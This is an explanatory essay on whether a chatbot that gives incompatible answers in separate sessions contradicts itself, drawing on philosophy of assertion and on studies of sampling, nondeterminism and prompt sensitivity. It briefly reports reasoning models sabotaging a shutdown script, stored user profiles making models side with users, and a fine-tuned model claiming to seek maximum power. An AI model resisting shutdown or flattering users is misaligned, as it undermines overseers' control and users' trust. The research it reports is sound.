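# When a chatbot gives incompatible answers in different sessions: one speaker contradicting itself, or several speakers?

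## What would it take for a chatbot to contradict itself?

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Nearly all current chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. The network's weights, a very long list of numbers, store what it learned in training. They stay fixed afterwards, and every conversation with that model uses them. A session is one conversation that starts with an empty history, so it includes nothing that another user typed. People who ask the same chatbot the same question in separate sessions sometimes get answers that cannot both be true. One could describe this as one speaker contradicting itself or as several speakers disagreeing. Which description is right depends partly on what counts as the speaker and partly on what it takes for anyone, human or not, to contradict themselves.

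Suppose twenty people each open a new session with the same chatbot and type the same question: is a spoken agreement to sell a house in England legally binding? Fourteen get the answer no, and six get the answer yes. The correct answer is no, because the Law of Property (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1989 requires a contract for the sale of land to be in writing and signed by or for each party. Ana is one of the six who were told the agreement is binding, and Ben is one of the fourteen who were told it isn't.

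The sentences "the agreement is binding" and "the agreement is not binding" contradict each other however they were produced. At least one of them is false, and a reader can see that without knowing any English law. But this alone is no reason to say that somebody has contradicted himself. If Ana's uncle and Ben's aunt hold opposite opinions about house sales, one of them is wrong, but both can still be consistent.

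Answers can also be false without any self-contradiction. If all twenty answers had been yes, all twenty would have been false but consistent with each other. Six answers in the example are false whether one speaker gave all twenty or twenty speakers gave one each, so a finding of self-contradiction doesn't add to the number of errors. It does change who is responsible for them, and to whom.

### What a speaker takes on by asserting

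To assert something is to put it forward as true. Many philosophers hold that asserting also creates a commitment, which the speaker has until something ends it. Ball argues for this view in *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory* from the fact that people can retract assertions. A retraction can't undo the act of speaking, so it must cancel something else, and the obvious candidate is a state that the speaking brought about. The argument seems to work, at least for anyone who thinks that a retraction does more than express regret.

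What the commitment requires is less clear. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, compares two types of answer. On liability accounts, which Shapiro associates with the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, the speaker is answerable, roughly, if the claim turns out to be false. On dialectical accounts, which Shapiro associates with Robert Brandom and finds more defensible, a speaker who is challenged has to give reasons for the claim or withdraw it.

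Brandom's version pairs commitment with entitlement. A speaker who makes a claim takes on responsibility for showing her entitlement to it, meaning her right to make it. Hearers may then repeat the claim and refer any challenger to her for the reasons. Making one claim also commits her to others. Graves (2020), in *Responsibility and the Unity of Self*, repeats Brandom's example of a coin. A speaker can choose whether to call the coin copper, but if she does, she is committed to its melting at 1084°C and loses the right to call it an electrical insulator. This holds even if she has never thought about melting points, because she doesn't decide what follows from "copper".

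On this picture, two claims are incompatible when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. A speaker can still be committed to both, just as a hotel can sell the same room twice for the same night and then have two obligations but the means to meet only one. A speaker with incompatible commitments contradicts itself and has something to put right.

Ball thinks that Brandom describes the obligation wrongly. Someone who sees a goldfinch in the yard and says so may have no further evidence to offer a persistent challenger, but still has a right to the claim. Someone who innocently repeats a lie has no such right, though he may have an excuse. Brandom can meet much of the point about lies, since he allows that a speaker can pass on a right to a claim only if she has that right herself. Ball instead proposes that a speaker who asserts something has an obligation to know it. On this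 account, if Ana tells her brother that his handshake deal is binding, she has no right to say so, however blameless she is. The choice between the two accounts matters little for self-contradiction, because nobody can know, or vindicate, both the claim that the agreement is binding and the claim that it isn't.

The philosopher Bart Geurts holds that a commitment is something one party owes another. Harris (2019) sets out this view in *Intention and commitment in speech acts* before attacking it. In symbols, C(a, b, p) means that person a owes it to person b to behave consistently with proposition p being true. The commitment also permits b to rely on p, and if b does so and p proves false, b can hold a responsible for the consequences. When a and b are the same person, the commitment is private, and Geurts treats a private commitment to p, where p is not a goal, as an aspect of believing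 p. Commitments to other people are social relations, and a speaker can have one without suspecting it or ever having had p in mind.

This makes commitment easier to use than belief when discussing chatbots. We can ask who is committed by the twenty answers, and to what, without first deciding whether a language model believes anything.

### One speaker, two hearers

Put a human being in the chatbot's place. A solicitor tells Ana on Monday that a spoken agreement to sell a house is binding, and on Tuesday she tells Ben that it is not. She now has two commitments:

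- C(solicitor, Ana, the agreement is binding)
- C(solicitor, Ben, the agreement is not binding)

The solicitor's two commitments conflict, even though she made them to different clients and didn't contradict herself to either one. Each requires her to act consistently with a proposition, and the same actions have to satisfy both. Suppose a third client asks on Wednesday whether a handshake obliges him to turn down a better offer. A yes would be inconsistent with what she told Ben, and a no would be inconsistent with what she told Ana.

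The same goes for responsibility. Ana thinks her purchase is safe, so she pays for a survey and stops looking at other houses. Ben thinks he is free to sell elsewhere, so he accepts a higher price. If the advice misled either of them, that client may hold the solicitor responsible. The solicitor could have worked out on Tuesday evening, without checking the law, that her advice had misled one of them. The same is true of promises. If a man promises his car to two friends for the same afternoon, each promise is consistent on its own, but he will have to break one of them.

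Geurts's idea that commitments have a direction explains why this kind of contradiction is hard to notice. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, Barney tells Betty that he will feed the cat. His commitment becomes common ground between him and Betty, but not between him and the neighbours. Similarly, "binding" enters the common ground between the solicitor and Ana, and "not binding" enters the common ground between the solicitor and Ben. Each common ground is internally consistent. Only the solicitor has conflicting commitments, and the conflict stays hidden until somebody compares the two answers.

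Harris would probably say that a hidden clash has little effect. One of his objections to Geurts is that commitments affect what people do only if they know about them. He imagines a speaker and a hearer who share a delusion about what the speaker said, and points out that they will act on the delusion rather than the real commitment. This looks right as a point about causes, but it doesn't show that the commitment has gone away. If the solicitor forgets Monday's conversation, Ana can still ring her and hold her to what she said, and "I forgot" would be an excuse for the lapse rather than a denial that she owed Ana anything.

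Harris's own theory of assertion raises a different worry. He holds that to assert something is to intend the hearer to believe it, partly by letting the hearer recognise that intention. A speaker can intend Ana to believe one thing and Ben to believe the opposite, and succeed with both, as liars often do. So if asserting were only a matter of intention, telling two people opposite things would involve no clash. But Harris also thinks that speech acts give rise to commitments, and he claims that his theory can explain how. The commitments made to Ana and Ben clash as long as assertions produce commitments, whether or not they consist in them.

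### Four conditions

A bearer is whatever holds a commitment and has to answer for it. Self-contradiction can then be defined as one bearer's having incompatible commitments at the same time, with neither withdrawn. That comes to four conditions:

1. **Same proposition.** One answer affirms what the other denies.
2. **Same bearer.** One party has both commitments.
3. **Overlapping time.** There is a period in which it has both.
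4. **No withdrawal.** It has not taken either of them back.

Ambiguous wording can make two answers seem contradictory when they concern different propositions. Over dinner the solicitor might tell Ana that a handshake is binding, meaning that decent people keep to one, and the next morning tell Ben that it is not binding, meaning that no court will enforce it. Those claims are compatible. Ball makes a similar point against Brandom, who sometimes writes as if the commitment were to a sentence. A woman who says "I am hungry" and then eats need not defend that sentence for the rest of the afternoon. Wording can also hide a real contradiction. "The seller can't back out now" and "either side may withdraw until both have signed" share hardly a word, but one speaker could not sincerely stand behind both, for the same reason that Brandom's coin could not be both copper and an insulator. Anyone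 counting how often chatbots give incompatible answers therefore cannot just look for a yes and a no. In the house-sale example, the question asks about legal force and all twenty people typed the same words, so the answers concern the same proposition by stipulation.

The bearer condition fails whenever two people are involved. If Ana's solicitor says "binding" and Ben's solicitor says "not binding", one of them is wrong, but neither has contradicted herself. Brandom builds this into his account of conversation, writing in a passage that Graves quotes that "one interlocutor is not responsible for the inferential consequences of commitments undertaken by another". The person who speaks the words is not always the bearer. Ball discusses a translator who passes on someone else's false statement, and who has asserted nothing and so has nothing to answer for. An interpreter who worked for both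 solicitors would say "binding" to Ana and "not binding" to Ben on the same day without being committed to either.

According to Brandom, anyone who makes judgments has a duty to weed out incompatible commitments, and Graves explains that doing so is supposed to produce and sustain a unified self. With people the duty and the unity go together well enough, since a person who holds clashing opinions usually feels some pressure to sort them out once somebody points to the clash. But suppose that something gives clashing answers and never sorts them out, because nothing brings the answers together. It could be a single bearer of commitments failing in its duty, or it could never have been a single bearer, since the activity that produces unity isn't going on. Brandom's remarks, as Graves presents them, seem to leave both readings open, and much of the disagreement about chatbots is about which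 one to prefer.

A change of mind can defeat the time condition, but less often than one might expect. Suppose the solicitor privately concludes on Monday that spoken agreements are binding. On Tuesday she reads the Act and drops the idea, and on Wednesday she tells Ben that they are not binding. Her private commitment ended on Tuesday, so it never overlapped with her commitment to Ben. But if she had told Ana on Monday that spoken agreements are binding, privately changing her mind would not have ended her commitment to Ana. Ball separates the act of asserting, which happens at a moment, from the commitment, which begins then and lasts indefinitely. Only the commitments have to overlap, so two remarks made a year apart can easily meet the condition.

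To end a commitment to someone else, a speaker normally has to retract it. If the solicitor rings Ana on Thursday and says that she was wrong, Monday's advice no longer commits her to anything towards Ana, and she stops contradicting herself. Ball is explicit that retraction ends a commitment only from the time of the retraction onwards, so the solicitor was contradicting herself from her conversation with Ben on Tuesday until Thursday's call. The retraction also has to reach the person she made the commitment to. Harris agrees with Geurts that a speaker takes on no commitment by muttering something the hearer never notices, and it would be odd if a muttered retraction could release her from one. Telling Ben "I used to get this wrong" therefore doesn't end the solicitor's commitment to Ana.

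This matters a good deal for chatbots because they are quite good at retracting claims. According to Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, people expect an adult who asserts something to defend the claim against reasonable challenges, explain her reasons, not blatantly contradict it in the next moment, and retract it if it proves to have no support. They judge that advanced chatbots, though far from perfect, meet all of these expectations to an impressive degree. But one user can test this only within one conversation. Suppose Ana pastes the text of the Act into her session and gets an apology and a corrected answer. Five other people still have "binding" on their screens. If the bearer is Ana's session, the correction settles the matter for that bearer. If one bearer stands behind all twenty answers, it has withdrawn only one of six commitments and still contradicts itself.

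### The candidates, and what a user could complain of

There are four candidates for the bearer in the chatbot case.

The weights are the numbers that training produced, and all twenty sessions used the same ones. On this view, there is one speaker for as long as that model is in use, however many people talk to it.

A session is a single conversation with its own history. The example has twenty of them, and Ana's contains no trace of Ben's.

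The persona is the character the model presents, usually a helpful assistant with a name. Ana and Ben would both say they had been talking to it.

The company runs the product, the named service that users open on their phones, and may change it at any time. Williams and Bayne discuss Nickel's proposal that ultimately either people or companies are responsible for what a machine says, or nobody is. The responsibility would be much like a father's for what his eight-year-old says when he sends her to buy flour.

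Ana has a complaint whichever of these counts as the speaker, because it told her something false. The choice changes only whom her complaint is against. It matters more to Ben, who got a true answer. If each session is a separate speaker, Ben has no complaint, because his speaker told him the truth and never told anyone otherwise, and the mistake Ana read was another speaker's.

If the weights are the bearer and they meet all four conditions, Ben does have a complaint. The speaker that told him "not binding" was standing by "binding" to Ana at the same time, so on Brandom's account it was not entitled to either claim, even the true one that Ben was lucky to get as one of the fourteen. Ana can complain of inconsistency as well as falsehood, and since every session shares the weights, the other eighteen users could also complain of inconsistency.

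If the persona is what contradicted itself, it would be fair to complain about it as we would about an unreliable acquaintance who tells each listener something different. Ana or Ben could fairly ask the assistant which answer it stands by, and expect the same reply in their next session.

A complaint against the company goes to an organisation with staff and money. Ana could ask it for a correction, and perhaps ask it to pay for her survey. Ben could ask why it gave its customers opposite answers to the same question, and which answer it is prepared to defend.

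It is also possible that none of the four holds any commitment here. Some philosophers, including Almotahari (2025) in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, deny that present-day language models can assert anything, and perhaps nobody else asserts anything through them. Ana and Ben could then complain only as they might about a thermometer that gives two readings for the same room. They would have good reason to want the chatbot fixed, but nobody would have contradicted themselves.

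## Why does the same question get different answers in different sessions?

Ana and Ben typed the same words to the same model and got opposite answers. One possible cause is chance, because the software that runs a language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random. Rounding differences in the hardware can also change a reply. Other text that goes into the model with the user's question can change it too, and the user never sees some of that text.

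### From scores to words

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network takes the prompt as a list of tokens and uses its weights to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher score means the token is more likely to come next. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds that token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply.

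The random draw is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random it is, through this formula:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability and T is the temperature. The sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reply to the house-sale question must begin with "No" or "Yes", and the score for "No" is 0.847 higher. At T = 1, "No" is exp(0.847), or about 2.33, times as likely as "Yes", so the probabilities are 70% for "No" and 30% for "Yes". Halving the temperature doubles the gap to 1.694, which makes "No" 5.44 times as likely and changes the probabilities to about 84% and 16%. As T approaches 0, the ratio grows without limit and the probability of "No" approaches 100%. Dividing by zero is undefined, so when the temperature is set to zero, software picks the token with the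 highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

| Temperature | "No" | "Yes" | Expected "Yes" answers in 20 sessions | Chance that two sessions differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 7.9 | 48% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 6 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% | 3.1 | 26% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The scores and the weights behind them are the same in every row. At T = 1, the most likely result for a batch of twenty answers is fourteen "no" and six "yes", although only about 19% of batches have that exact split. Lowering the temperature makes the answers more alike, but not necessarily more accurate.

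According to *Latent Coherence* (2026), even researchers who reach models through a programming interface can't control the temperature of most reasoning models, the kind that write out their working before they answer. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) couldn't change it for Claude Sonnet 5 and had to use the provider's default.

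On many questions, one answer has nearly all the probability, rather than a 70/30 split. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, read the probabilities directly instead of sampling. He asked an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to answer nine political questions with ratings from 0 to 9, and on eight of them a single digit had more than 95% of the probability. Repeated sampling can give equally uniform results. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) paired opinion-poll questions with personas and ran each of 100 pairings fifty times. Fifty-seven pairings produced the same answer every time.

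A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Meyer and colleagues asked two models 99 trivia questions, then sampled three more answers to each. DeepSeek Flash got nine questions wrong, and on four of those it repeated the error in all three extra answers.

### How one draw steers the rest of a reply

Once the software has drawn a token, the network processes it the same way as the words the user typed. If "Yes" comes first, the most likely continuation is a sentence that follows naturally from it, so Ana's reply goes on to explain why a handshake deal binds the seller. Ben's reply starts with "No" and goes on to discuss the 1989 Act. The two replies may have hardly a sentence in common, even though the difference began with a single draw.

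*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) calls a token a "forking token" if replacing it with a likely alternative would change the outcome of the whole text. Suppose someone asks who the British head of state is, and the reply begins by working out the date. If the model samples "2021", the reply will name Elizabeth II, but if it samples "2024", the reply will name Charles III. Most sampling choices should change only the phrasing.

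A token that looks trivial can change the answer. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a maths problem about a birthday party, which a small Llama model began to solve with "There are 4 friends". When a comma came next, the solution left out the birthday host, but when "invited" came next, it counted everybody and reached the right answer. The experimenters got "invited" by adjusting the model's internal workings, not by sampling, but the word was already among the unmodified model's top three choices, so a random draw could have picked it.

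Written reasoning adds many more places where replies can fork, because the software may draw hundreds or thousands of tokens before it reaches the answer. The overall chance of "no" is then a sum over all the lines of reasoning that might come first:

P(no) = Σ_r P(r) × P(no | r)

Suppose that 70% of sessions bring up the 1989 Act in their reasoning and then almost always conclude "no". The other 30% bring up the general rule that spoken contracts are binding in England, and almost always conclude "yes". Twenty sessions would split about fourteen to six. They would diverge when one rule or the other entered the text, and by the time each session reached its answer, that answer would have a probability close to 100%. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) makes a related point, that sessions starting from the same text might come to hold different beliefs because their sampled reasoning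 differed.

More forks don't necessarily lead to more disagreement. If nearly every line of reasoning eventually reached the Act, written reasoning would make the twenty answers more alike.

### Different answers at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different replies even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw to vary them. The differences come from how computers add numbers.

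Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

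A chatbot service processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chips divide up their sums. Ana's scores can therefore differ from Ben's in the last digits because more people were using the service when she asked, even though none of their text gets into her session.

Researchers disagree somewhat about this explanation. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute the varying order to the many calculations a chip runs in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab quotes their account and calls it incomplete, because repeating the same calculation on the same chip with the same batch gives results identical to the last digit. Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size as well as the number and type of chips, so their results fit either account.

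To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company substituted routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

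That fix makes the service slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, a set of requests that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version of the new routines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a later system that builds on the same method. A company could probably remove this source of variation if it accepted slower service.

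Queens is part of New York City, so the first difference between the Feynman replies was not a contradiction. Rounding could turn a "no" directly into a "yes" only if the two were almost tied. Yuan and colleagues show it reversing the order of two ordinary words. In one run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. A shift of that size would be far too small to reverse a lead of 70% to 30%. If the house-sale replies began with the answer, Ana and Ben would both have read "no" at temperature zero.

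Rounding has more chances to change an answer when a model writes out long reasoning, because one near-tie among thousands of tokens can change all the text that follows. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of chips and batch sizes. Across these combinations, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The two models that didn't write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on the same problems. The variation almost disappeared when the researchers used more digits in the calculations.

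Changing only the number format a model runs in can change its answers. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), a very small model gave identical outputs every time it ran in one 16-bit format, but only 41% of its outputs matched those from another 16-bit format.

The company may also have changed the model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists silent updates behind an unchanged model name among the reasons outputs vary. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) warns that such drift is systematic but looks like random noise to anyone comparing only a few answers. If Ana had asked in March and Ben in June, they might have used different weights without knowing it. The house-sale example rules this out by stipulation.

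### When sessions receive different text

A user's question is only part of what the model receives. Companies usually add a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation. Many products also insert notes about the user saved from earlier conversations, so a session can start with an empty conversation history and still include information about the person who opened it.

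Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste the same thirteen prompts into their own accounts. They also sent the prompts directly to the same models, with no stored data. When asked for company recommendations, the models named Tesla in 93% of the direct answers but only 35% of those from users' accounts. On one multiple-choice question about medicine, each of the four possible answers was given to at least one user.

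Wang and colleagues deliberately chose medical questions whose answers already varied, so we can't treat this rate as typical. Besides storing different data about each user, the accounts may have had different system prompts from the direct calls. Still, thousands of people ask identical questions from separate accounts, like those 800 users, and laboratory tests that leave out stored data will tend to underestimate how much the answers they receive differ.

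Stored notes can also push answers in a particular direction. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 people and had models give personal advice with and without that material. Adding a short profile of the user made Gemini 2.5 Pro's advice 45% more likely to side with the user. The increase was 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. If Ana's notes record how much she wants the house, they might similarly raise her chance of reading "yes", but this is a guess, because the study tested personal advice and not questions of law.

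The tone of a system prompt alone can change a model's answers. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave twelve models ten questions from an international survey of values. They repeated one prompt with different random seeds to measure the effect of sampling, and separately varied the system prompt between neutral, friendly and combative wording. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on a map of national values, which is comparable to the distance between real countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. They found zero sampling variation in Claude Sonnet 4.6, but this is weak evidence of consistency because they ran that model on deterministic settings.

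### How much does wording still matter?

Sclar, Choi and colleagues made prompt sensitivity a standard topic in 2023. They changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capitals, spacing and separators, and found large changes in accuracy. Later researchers found similar effects from rewording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model.

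Some of the reported sensitivity came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models with twelve versions of each prompt. Conventional scoring sometimes marked a correct answer wrong because its wording or format was unexpected. With such scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on one science test had a standard deviation of 0.28 across the twelve versions. When another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.005.

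But a model's answers can change even when its average accuracy doesn't. If a new wording corrects ten answers and spoils ten others, the average stays the same although twenty answers have changed. Hua and colleagues also had people check a sample of the answers, and only 73% of the questions were consistently right or consistently wrong across all twelve versions. On the other 27%, at least one change of wording turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Hua and colleagues treat the 73% as evidence of stability, which is fair if the aim is to rank models, but 27% is a lot for two people comparing their answers.

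More recent models remain sensitive to some changes. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the correct answers. They recorded the loss of accuracy from the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over the tests:

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, odd spacing and other damage to words | 6.5 points | 9.3 points |
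| Extra characters around the prompt | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |
| Added context, such as a persona or emotional phrase | 1.6 points | 4.8 points |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 points | 5.7 points |

Written reasoning helped only a little, reducing Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from 2.79 points to 2.38 under three of the most damaging changes to words. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they could not separate the effect of wording from chance. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

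Other tests have found less sensitivity. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compares 262 prompts about conflicting priorities with paraphrases and finds no statistically reliable shift in which priorities four models put first. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked twenty short factual questions in three ways, for example neutrally, with a promised reward and with a threatened punishment, and the leading commercial models gave highly consistent answers.

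Task difficulty probably explains part of the difference. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) reports scores for 12,000 instructions, each in eleven versions. Instructions with higher average scores had a smaller spread between versions, and the relationship accounts for about 70% of the variation. Some of this relationship is arithmetic, since scores near the maximum have little room to vary. But it fits the results of Hua and colleagues, whose human checkers found answers consistently correct on 86% of questions in a school science test and only 52% in a graduate-level one. Careful wording seems to matter most on questions that are already hard for a model.

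### Chance and reasons

One pair of conflicting answers can't show whether chance or wording caused the conflict. To separate the two, researchers have to repeat each prompt exactly and compare how much the answers vary within a prompt and between prompts. The split depends on which feature of the answers they measure. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt explains 36% of the variation in how original the ideas were, and repeated sampling explains 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt explains 4% and sampling explains 34%.

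If Ana's and Ben's sessions received exactly the same text, nothing in Ben's session could justify a different answer. The 1989 Act is a good reason to answer "no", but it was just as good a reason in Ana's session. Ana's reply may offer a persuasive argument for "yes", but that argument is also a product of the random draws, and there is no reason why she rather than Ben should have received it. The same is true if the difference came from rounding.

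Different text sometimes does justify a different answer. The Act doesn't require writing for contracts made at a public auction, where the fall of the hammer can bind both sides. Suppose Ana's stored notes include her plan to bid for a house at an auction on Friday, and the chatbot's "yes" in her session is about that sale. A solicitor who knew about the auction might well have given her the same answer. Ana's "yes" and Ben's "no" would then concern different kinds of sale, and both could be true.

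A typo in Ana's question, or a note that she loves the garden, might change the answer too, but no solicitor would change their advice because of either. Such differences can explain why Ana read "yes", but they don't support that answer. Their effects are partly predictable, unlike those of a random draw. Someone who found that a particular wording was responsible could use it again and expect "yes" more often. Often both affect the answer. A stored note might raise the probability of "yes" from 30% to 50%, and a random draw would still determine which answer Ana saw. She would see the answer, but not the probabilities and perhaps not the note.

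## How often are the answers incompatible and not just different?

Two replies to the same question almost always differ in wording, and they can differ in substance without contradicting each other. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) gives an example in which Google's Gemini 3.1 answered the same question about Linux file permissions several times. Two replies recommended the same default settings, but only one also suggested stricter settings for private files. One adviser could have given both replies, depending on how thorough they were being. The study also found replies that one adviser could not sincerely believe at the same time, because they contradicted each other about which protections HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, provides.

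Ana's and Ben's answers conflict, as the replies about HTTPS do. To measure how common such conflicts are, researchers have to separate them from harmless variation and rule out cases where a consistent speaker could reasonably answer yes one time and no another.

### Ambiguity and indifference

Graham and colleagues name two such excuses. One is ambiguity. If a question is interpreted differently in two sessions, "yes" and "no" can both be right, as with the solicitor who meant morally binding at dinner and legally binding the next morning.

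Ambiguity can also make a model look as if it has a hidden goal. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told reasoning models to work through a series of problems and to allow a shutdown if one came. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Two other researchers later rewrote the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, and most of the resistance disappeared. The models had probably resolved an unclear instruction in different ways.

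The other excuse for seemingly incompatible answers is indifference. A shopper with no preference between two tins of soup can take the left one on Monday and the right one on Tuesday without changing her mind. But if an interviewer made her say each day which tin was better, and didn't let her call them equally good, she would seem to contradict herself.

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested how much a forced choice affects a model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues had made models choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that GPT-4o valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o every pairing of eleven countries, in both orders, and ran each comparison three times. Its answers produced a ranking of countries on a four-point scale, which forced it to lean one way or the other, but when a five-point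 scale added a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" in 100% of the comparisons.

Once GPT-4o could decline to choose, it gave the same answer every time, which shows that opposite answers to a forced choice are poor evidence of incompatible commitments. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o was indifferent. A company would probably train a chatbot to answer "no preference" anyway, and something must have produced the ranking, even if it was only a loose association with the countries' names.

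Earlier researchers had already found that forced answers can mislead. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies that had given language models a popular political questionnaire, and found that most had made the models pick a listed option. When models didn't have to choose one, their answers changed in substance, and they changed again when the models could write freely. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, however, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested models on 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics and found them relatively consistent across paraphrases, translations and answer formats, though less so on euthanasia than on Thanksgiving.

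Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often moved the answers by more than one standard deviation of the differences between countries. All these tests changed the question or the form of the answer, so they don't measure how often a model contradicts itself when every user types the same words and the model can answer freely.

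### Counting incompatible positions

In October 2026, Graham and colleagues measured how often a model's answers are incompatible, using 175 short questions that were each meant to have only one reasonable reading. They chose questions with high stakes or a clearly desirable answer, so that the model was unlikely to be indifferent. One asks whether somebody who has drunk four beers in two hours, but feels fine, can drive home on quiet streets. Another asks whether it is all right to keep the cash from a lost wallet and post the wallet back. Others are about the model itself, such as what tools it has or whether it has goals its developers didn't intend. The model can reason first and answer in any form. It can also say that a question is unclear, and saying so every time counts as a single position.

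They put each question to each model 20 times. A judge, the language model Claude Opus 4.8, then read all 20 replies side by side and sorted them into groups, so that replies in the same group were compatible and replies in different groups were not. The spread of replies over the groups is their entropy:

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Here p_k is the fraction of replies in group k. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. In the house-sale example, the groups hold 70% and 30% of the replies:

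H = −(0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3) = 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 nats

Raising e to the power H converts the entropy into an effective number of positions, which is the number of equally common positions that would give the same entropy. For the house-sale example it is about 1.84. Twenty compatible replies would give 0 nats, or one position, and an even split between two positions would give 0.69 nats, or two positions. One reply incompatible with the other nineteen would give 0.20 nats, or 1.22 positions.

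An older measure, semantic entropy, uses the same formula but forms the groups differently. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes it as grouping two replies together only if each entails the other. Suppose seven of the fourteen "no" replies mention the 1989 Act and seven don't. The longer replies entail the shorter ones but not vice versa, so strict semantic entropy would find three groups, of seven, seven and six, and give 1.10 nats. Graham and colleagues' method would keep the fourteen together and give 0.61, which is right if the aim is to count contradictions.

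Noncommittal replies are hard to group by compatibility. "Ask a solicitor" is compatible with both "binding" and "not binding", which are incompatible with each other. No grouping can keep both compatible pairs together and the incompatible pair apart, so the judge has to decide where the noncommittal reply belongs.

#### Commercial models and altered ones

Sixteen commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4o mini to Claude Fable 5, averaged 0.06 nats, or about 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 replies were compatible on 71% to 94% of the 175 questions. The most consistent model therefore gave incompatible replies to about ten questions, and the least consistent to about fifty.

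Quite different patterns could produce the same average. A model would score 0.06 if its answers split 14 to 6 on one question in ten and never split on the rest, or if they split 19 to 1 on three questions in ten.

Some models scored badly, so the measure doesn't simply give every model a score near zero. Graham and colleagues tested several versions of GPT-4.1 that had received further training on one narrow kind of text. One of them, the "insecure code" model, was trained on coding requests and answers with undisclosed security flaws. It scored 0.89 nats, or about 2.4 positions per question. When asked 20 times who it was, the original GPT-4.1 took the same position every time, while the insecure code model gave five incompatible identities, which may or may not amount to five personas. When asked about unintended goals, the insecure code model said in one reply that it strove for maximum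 power and in another that it wanted to make the world a better place.

General damage to the model explains some of this. The insecure-code model solved 78% of school maths problems, against 94% for the original. But when Graham and colleagues trained a version on longer answers that included reasoning, it solved 93% of the problems and still scored about 0.62 nats, roughly the spread of the house-sale example. Two other altered models, trained on politically slanted economics answers, became as consistent as the original once half the training text was ordinary material. Training seems to produce consistency, and narrow further training seems able to undo it, though Graham and colleagues ran only a few such trials.

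#### How far to trust the judge

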